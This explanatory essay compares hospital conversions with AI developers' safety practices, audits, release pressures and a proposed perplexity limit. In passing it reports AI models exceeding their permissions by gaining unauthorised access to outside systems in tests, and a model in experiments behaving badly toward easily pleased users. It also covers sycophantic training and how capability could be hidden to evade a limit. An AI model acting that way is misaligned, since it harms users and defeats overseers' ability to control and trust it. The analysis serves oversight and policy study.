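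### What hospital promises suggest

The dispute over Mission Hospital shows that outsiders can check whether a service exists more easily than whether it is good. Some of OpenAI's terms are likewise easier to check than others. Anyone can count directors or see whether a report has appeared, but terms such as the promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" set no clear minimum.

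Regulators may also relax a promise that an operator breaks, as Massachusetts did when Steward closed Quincy Medical Center early. If OpenAI ran short of money, the two states could face a similar choice between relaxing a term and endangering the company.

Another weakness is the short time for review. Under the memorandum, California would have three weeks to examine a change of control, starting once OpenAI has supplied all the important facts. That is enough time to ask a court for a delay but not to repeat the review of the 2025 restructuring, which took Jennings's office more than a year with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Such lawsuits can take a long time, as North Carolina's suit over Mission has.

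These hospital cases probably make promises look weaker than they usually are. Steward and Mission are well known because things went wrong, and conditions that a buyer kept would attract little attention. OpenAI's terms are also better drafted in some respects. They have no end date, whereas Mission's protections last ten years. OpenAI has accepted a named court in advance, while HCA now disputes North Carolina's authority to enforce its agreement.

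The biggest difference is that OpenAI's original nonprofit still has a say in the business. After most hospital sales, the old charity has given up its say over care, and an outside monitor has to find out what the new owner is doing. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee with access to the company's information and the power to stop a release, which no hospital monitor in these cases had. But the conversion foundations of the 1990s were independent of the businesses they came from, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in the company it supervises. If a halted release cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper at the October 2025 valuation, and its committee must ignore that loss when deciding whether to stop a release.

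Hospital results are a much weaker guide to what OpenAI's customers should expect. Deaths rose after public hospitals went private partly because the hospitals lost subsidies and staff, whereas OpenAI's restructuring was meant to bring money in. ChatGPT's users can also switch to a rival more easily than patients in western North Carolina can find another trauma centre. Being able to switch protects users from a worse product but not from dangers they cannot see, and it does not protect people who never chose to use OpenAI's models but could still be harmed by them.

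## Which hospital mechanisms carry over to AI developers

OpenAI's restructuring resembled a hospital conversion in its legal form, but that doesn't show whether the pressures that changed care on hospital wards also affect daily work at AI companies. The hospital researchers did not study AI companies, and evaluators of AI companies did not compare them with hospitals, so every parallel between the two is an inference. In the table, "carries over" means that the same thing has happened at a developer at least once. "Not shown" means that evidence is missing, though the mechanism could still operate.

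| Mechanism | Hospital evidence | Conditions it needs | Evidence at AI developers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting work whose value no dashboard shows | Fairly strong that fewer nurses means more deaths | The work costs money now and its absence shows late | Gaps in tests and safeguards, but no public staffing figures | Partly |
| A revenue-linked metric overruling professionals | Strong on the pressure at one chain, weak on harm | Managers can replace or ignore the professionals | One release that went ahead despite testers' unease | Carries over |
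| Selecting profitable users | Strong for privatized public hospitals, disputed for private equity | Some people bring in much more than others for the same service | No documented case | Not shown |
| Debt and short horizons | Strong at Steward, uncertain elsewhere | Fixed payments, and owners who take the cash out | Huge computing commitments, but ample cash | Not shown |
| Gaming of thresholds | Strong in England, though the target still saved lives | A pass mark, and a way to reach it without the intended work | Shown for training scores, not for safety limits | Partly |
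| Weaker commitments after a change of ownership | A few well-documented cases | Vague promises and a weak enforcer | Commitments weakened both with and without a change of ownership | Partly |

### Safety work that nobody counts

A hospital that cuts nurses saves money this month, while the harm comes later and is spread thinly across many patients. Cutting safety work at an AI developer has similar timing. A test that finds no fault looks like wasted time, and users don't notice when a safeguard stops working.

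Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. Such a gap can happen without cost-cutting, so it is evidence that a product can work normally for a long time without a safeguard, but not that financial pressure removes safeguards. The same is true of OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before April 2025.

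METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report, in which Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Similarly, a low death rate at a hospital with healthy patients is poor evidence that the staff could cope with sicker people.

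Financial pressure probably affects safety work at AI developers differently from nursing in hospitals. Wages are a large part of a hospital's costs, so cutting nursing posts saves a lot. A leading developer usually spends far more on computing than on safety staff, but testing can delay a release. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day, and 50 testers cost $1 million a year each. Dismissing all the testers would save $50 million a year, while releasing the model two weeks early would bring in $280 million. A developer in a hurry therefore has more reason to shorten the tests than to dismiss the testers.

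Outsiders can hardly check whether this happens. Researchers could measure staffing at American hospitals because hospitals report it to the government, but AI developers publish no regular, comparable figures on safety staff or on how many days each model spends in testing. Without such figures, nobody can study safety staffing and testing at AI developers the way McHugh and colleagues studied nurse staffing in Queensland.

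There is also evidence that developers accept some costs for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic in October 2026 by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the measures were costly but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

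### Judgment against the figures

Managers at Health Management Associates graded emergency doctors on admissions and had some of them removed. OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease was a much milder case, since nobody appears to have threatened the testers and a user's thumbs-up earns no revenue directly. It still fits the hospital pattern, because OpenAI gave more weight to a metric that rose when users were pleased than to the people whose job was to judge the model.

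HMA had to get doctors to change their decisions, and some refused. A developer that adds user approval to the reward signal changes the model's answers directly through training, so no one has to agree to each answer. Only the staff who choose the reward signals and test the result are in a position to object, and there are far fewer of them than there were doctors at HMA's 70 hospitals.

In May 2026, the American College of Physicians (ACP), a professional body for internal medicine doctors, called for regulators to protect doctors' clinical judgment from investor pressure. AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026) summarises the ACP's position paper. An equivalent rule at an AI developer would let named testers delay a release without a manager's consent. At OpenAI, managers still decide which problems are serious enough to block a release.

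### Subscribers and advertisers

Public hospitals admitted fewer Medicaid patients, who bring in less money than privately insured ones, after they were privatized. AI developers have a different reason to prefer some users to others, which depends on who pays them.

A subscription works like Medicare's fixed payment for a hospital stay, because the developer receives the same amount however much it provides. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the developer one cent, the developer keeps $17 from someone who asks for 300 answers and loses $10 on someone who asks for 3,000. Advertising works more like payment for each service, which rewards a hospital for doing more whether or not the patient needs it. If the service is free and each answer carries an advertisement that earns two cents, the same two users bring in $3 and $30 after costs.

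Subscribers also pay for themselves and can cancel if the product disappoints them. Advertisers pay for the user's attention, so a user's regret matters to them only if the user leaves. Advertising should therefore give a developer a stronger incentive than subscriptions to train for engagement. Meta, which trained its AI characters on predicted engagement, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. OpenAI, which says it does not measure success by time spent, began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. The ads give OpenAI a new reason to care about time spent, but they are not evidence that it has changed how it trains its models.

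A developer that sells advertising wants more users, including people with little money, so none of this amounts to patient selection. But a model could still select among users by treating some of them differently in conversation. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to recognise the few simulated users who were easy to please and behaved badly only towards them. It is unknown whether this happens in commercial products.

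### Computing bills and the pressure to hurry

Steward's owners sold its hospitals' land and paid themselves dividends. The hospitals then had to rent the land back, which left too little money to pay suppliers. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a long contract for computing power, which the company may have to pay for even if its revenue is lower than expected.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company has on hand. If those commitments were spread evenly over eight years, they would come to $100 billion a year, and the cash would cover about 16 months of them with no revenue. A sharp fall in sales could then put pressure on all the spending the company is free to cut, as rent did at Steward.

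The differences from Steward are large, however. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held almost all of it, whereas Steward's owners had taken out hundreds of millions. Anthropic also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Shareholders who lose their money cannot evict a company from its buildings, as an unpaid landlord can. Some of the risk lies with other companies, which borrow to build data centres and rent them to developers. If one of those companies failed, its lenders would be hurt before any safety team was affected.

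At AI developers, the pressure for quick results may come from competition instead of a planned resale. A private equity fund plans to sell a hospital within a few years, but Anthropic's founders will keep much of the control through a special class of share that protects them from impatient shareholders. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Founders who believe this have a reason to hurry even without pressure from a lender or a buyer.

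*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect a company against shareholders who later claim they were not told of the risk, but it does not oblige the company to spend anything on reducing it.

### Thresholds and the perplexity limit

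England's four-hour limit produced a spike of departures just before the deadline. Safety thresholds at AI developers can also attract results just within the limit. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In the private version, Anthropic also said that an overall speed-up of more than a factor of two seemed plausible.

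The public statement may have been true, just as a stay of three hours and 59 minutes is within the four-hour limit, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This does not prove gaming, since Anthropic gave METR the less favorable figures. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows that the company updated its threshold for automated research, whereas English hospitals could move patients to meet their limit but could not change it.

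The same problem arises on a larger scale in a dispute about a limit shared by all developers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer view of its progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

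To calculate perplexity, a tester looks at the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then averages over N words:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p]

A model that gives every correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit is a minimum, and a developer could evade it only by making a model appear less capable than it is.

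Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called perplexity an excellent research tool but argued that it would be easy to game as a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model would give some correct words a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable.

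Subtler versions would be harder to detect. Suppose models may not score below 4, and a developer has one that scores 3.5. If the developer trains it to give the correct word only 1/800 of the probability it would otherwise give, on one word in 50, the score rises to 4, while its predictions on the other 98% of words could stay almost the same. Larsen and colleagues therefore think that a limit would need either good faith from developers or technically skilled auditors, who would read the training methods and data and try to bring out hidden abilities.

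*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up clicks at that stage, so a badly designed limit could push companies towards the kind of training that went wrong in April 2025.

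How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improved 52% as fast when their perplexity stayed the same (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain, particularly if companies put all their effort into what the cap doesn't cover.

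Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and the rules could improve. The four-hour limit gives their view some support, since it appears to have saved thousands of lives even though hospitals admitted patients needlessly to meet it. But the easiest way for hospitals to meet that limit was to treat people faster, which helped patients, whereas developers might find it easiest to meet a perplexity limit by hiding a model's ability or building that ability in another way, neither of which makes anyone safer.

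### Promises without a sale

Steward closed a hospital that it had promised to keep open, and HCA disputes North Carolina's authority to enforce the promises HCA made when it bought Mission Health. OpenAI's October 2025 terms require it to put its mission ahead of profit in fewer decisions than its 2019 structure did. It is too early to say whether OpenAI will break the new terms.

Anthropic's record suggests that a commitment can weaken without a change of ownership. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, criticised the company for dropping a commitment from the third version of its scaling policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. The company had committed to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. No new owner had asked for it. Competition is a more likely reason, since a company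 that stops alone may lose its place to another.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The call and the acceleration are consistent if Amodei thinks that only a joint slowdown would help, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish that belief from a preference not to slow down. A state attorney general can at least take HCA to court, whereas no outside party negotiated the policy that Anthropic changed.

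### One model, many users and no public record

A hospital's failings mostly affect its own patients, but a fault in an AI model can reach all of a developer's users at once, because the developer may serve the same model to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update. If the update had seriously harmed one user in a million, about 500 people would have been harmed. They would have been so widely scattered that few doctors would have seen more than one case.

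The same arrangement makes repairs quick. OpenAI restored the earlier version about a day after deciding to, while Mid Staffordshire took many months to fill even a few of its nursing posts. But somebody has to notice the fault first. The flattery was visible within a weekend because users posted examples of it, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice might go unnoticed for months.

Developers can also run better experiments than hospital researchers. Nobody can assign hospitals to private equity firms at random, so Kannan and colleagues had to rely on matched comparisons. A developer can give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and attribute any later difference between the groups to the version. If it asked those users six months later about their debts, health and friendships, it could learn more about harm in one trial than hospital researchers learned in years.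 Companies already run A/B tests, but most last days or weeks and count only what the software already records.

Medicare claims link millions of patients to hospitals, treatments and dates of death, and researchers outside the hospitals can analyse them. No comparable public record links conversations with a chatbot to what later happened to the user, and even the developer usually sees only the conversation.

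Anthropic's search for its own security incidents shows how much depends on the company. After models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff preparing material for METR then found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The search was thorough, but no outsider could have started it. Another limitation is that it looked for break-ins, which leave traces such as web addresses, whereas a bad decision someone makes after a conversation may leave none.

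### Minimums for testing

Each of the main hospital remedies has a possible AI counterpart, though some are much less effective for AI developers. Queensland's nurse ratio works partly because anyone on the ward can check it by counting. A comparable rule might require developers to give outside testers a minimum number of days to examine a model before release. Compliance would be easy to check and hard to fake, but a fixed period would be too long for a minor update and too short for a major one, much as a fixed nurse ratio doesn't account for how sick the patients are.

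The companies' existing pledges are less precise. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to form internal teams by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitment sets no minimum team size, so a team of three would appear to meet it. The six companies are also due to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

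### Reviews and reports

The ACP's paper describes how hospital and medical deals escape review. Buyers must notify the federal government only of deals above a threshold, which the government adjusts each year and AJMC gives as $111.4 million. Private equity firms often buy many small practices in deals that each fall below the threshold. In 28% of American metropolitan areas, a single firm now has more than 30% of the market in a medical specialty. The number of private equity deals in health care grew by 167% from 2010 to 2020, while full-time posts at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that review them, fell by 17%. The ACP wants more disclosure and stronger enforcement of competition law.

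Model releases can escape scrutiny in a similar way. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had looked harmless when OpenAI tested them separately. A rule requiring review only for major new models would miss small updates that together changed a model's behaviour, so reviewers would need to look at the total change since the last review.

The United States has a weak form of review before release. A June 2026 order lets developers give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the government cannot block a launch. Massachusetts and North Carolina obtained conditions from hospital buyers because the sellers needed the states' cooperation. The national security agencies have little to bargain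 with because they cannot block a launch, and a review of hacking ability would not detect a model's tendency to flatter users.

Whistleblower rewards are the hardest mechanism to carry over. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, but it applies only when a company has billed the government falsely. A company whose chatbot harms users usually has not done so, which leaves no recovered money to share. A new law could instead pay whistleblowers from fines. California's SB 53 already protects some AI workers who report dangers, but protection from dismissal is a weaker incentive than a share of a settlement.

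The other route is for companies to report their own incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first meeting of the White House's AI task force, which told developers in October 2026 to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." HMA's executives would probably not have reported their own admission targets, so self-reporting is a poor substitute for reports from protected insiders.

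### What outside auditors could do

The six companies have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by the end of January. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that day.

Outside evaluation has a short history at these companies, and its terms have changed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might slip out of control. For the October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. That month Anthropic announced that six METR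 staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, with no company veto over their published analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Better access did not make the evidence public. METR's November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and it lists what METR could and could not discuss. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details might help rivals move faster. That reason is sensible, since publishing training methods could speed up the race that worries Amodei, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check it. The ACP's complaint about private equity is simpler, because financial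 records that regulators cannot see rarely contain anything dangerous to publish.

Auditors also need some power over what happens after they report their findings. HMA replaced one group of emergency doctors even after a chart review had cleared them. Medicare's auditors, by contrast, could take money back, and they did reduce unnecessary admissions. The six companies' auditors will be closer to HMA's reviewer in how much power they have unless a regulator, a court or the companies' own boards must act on their findings.
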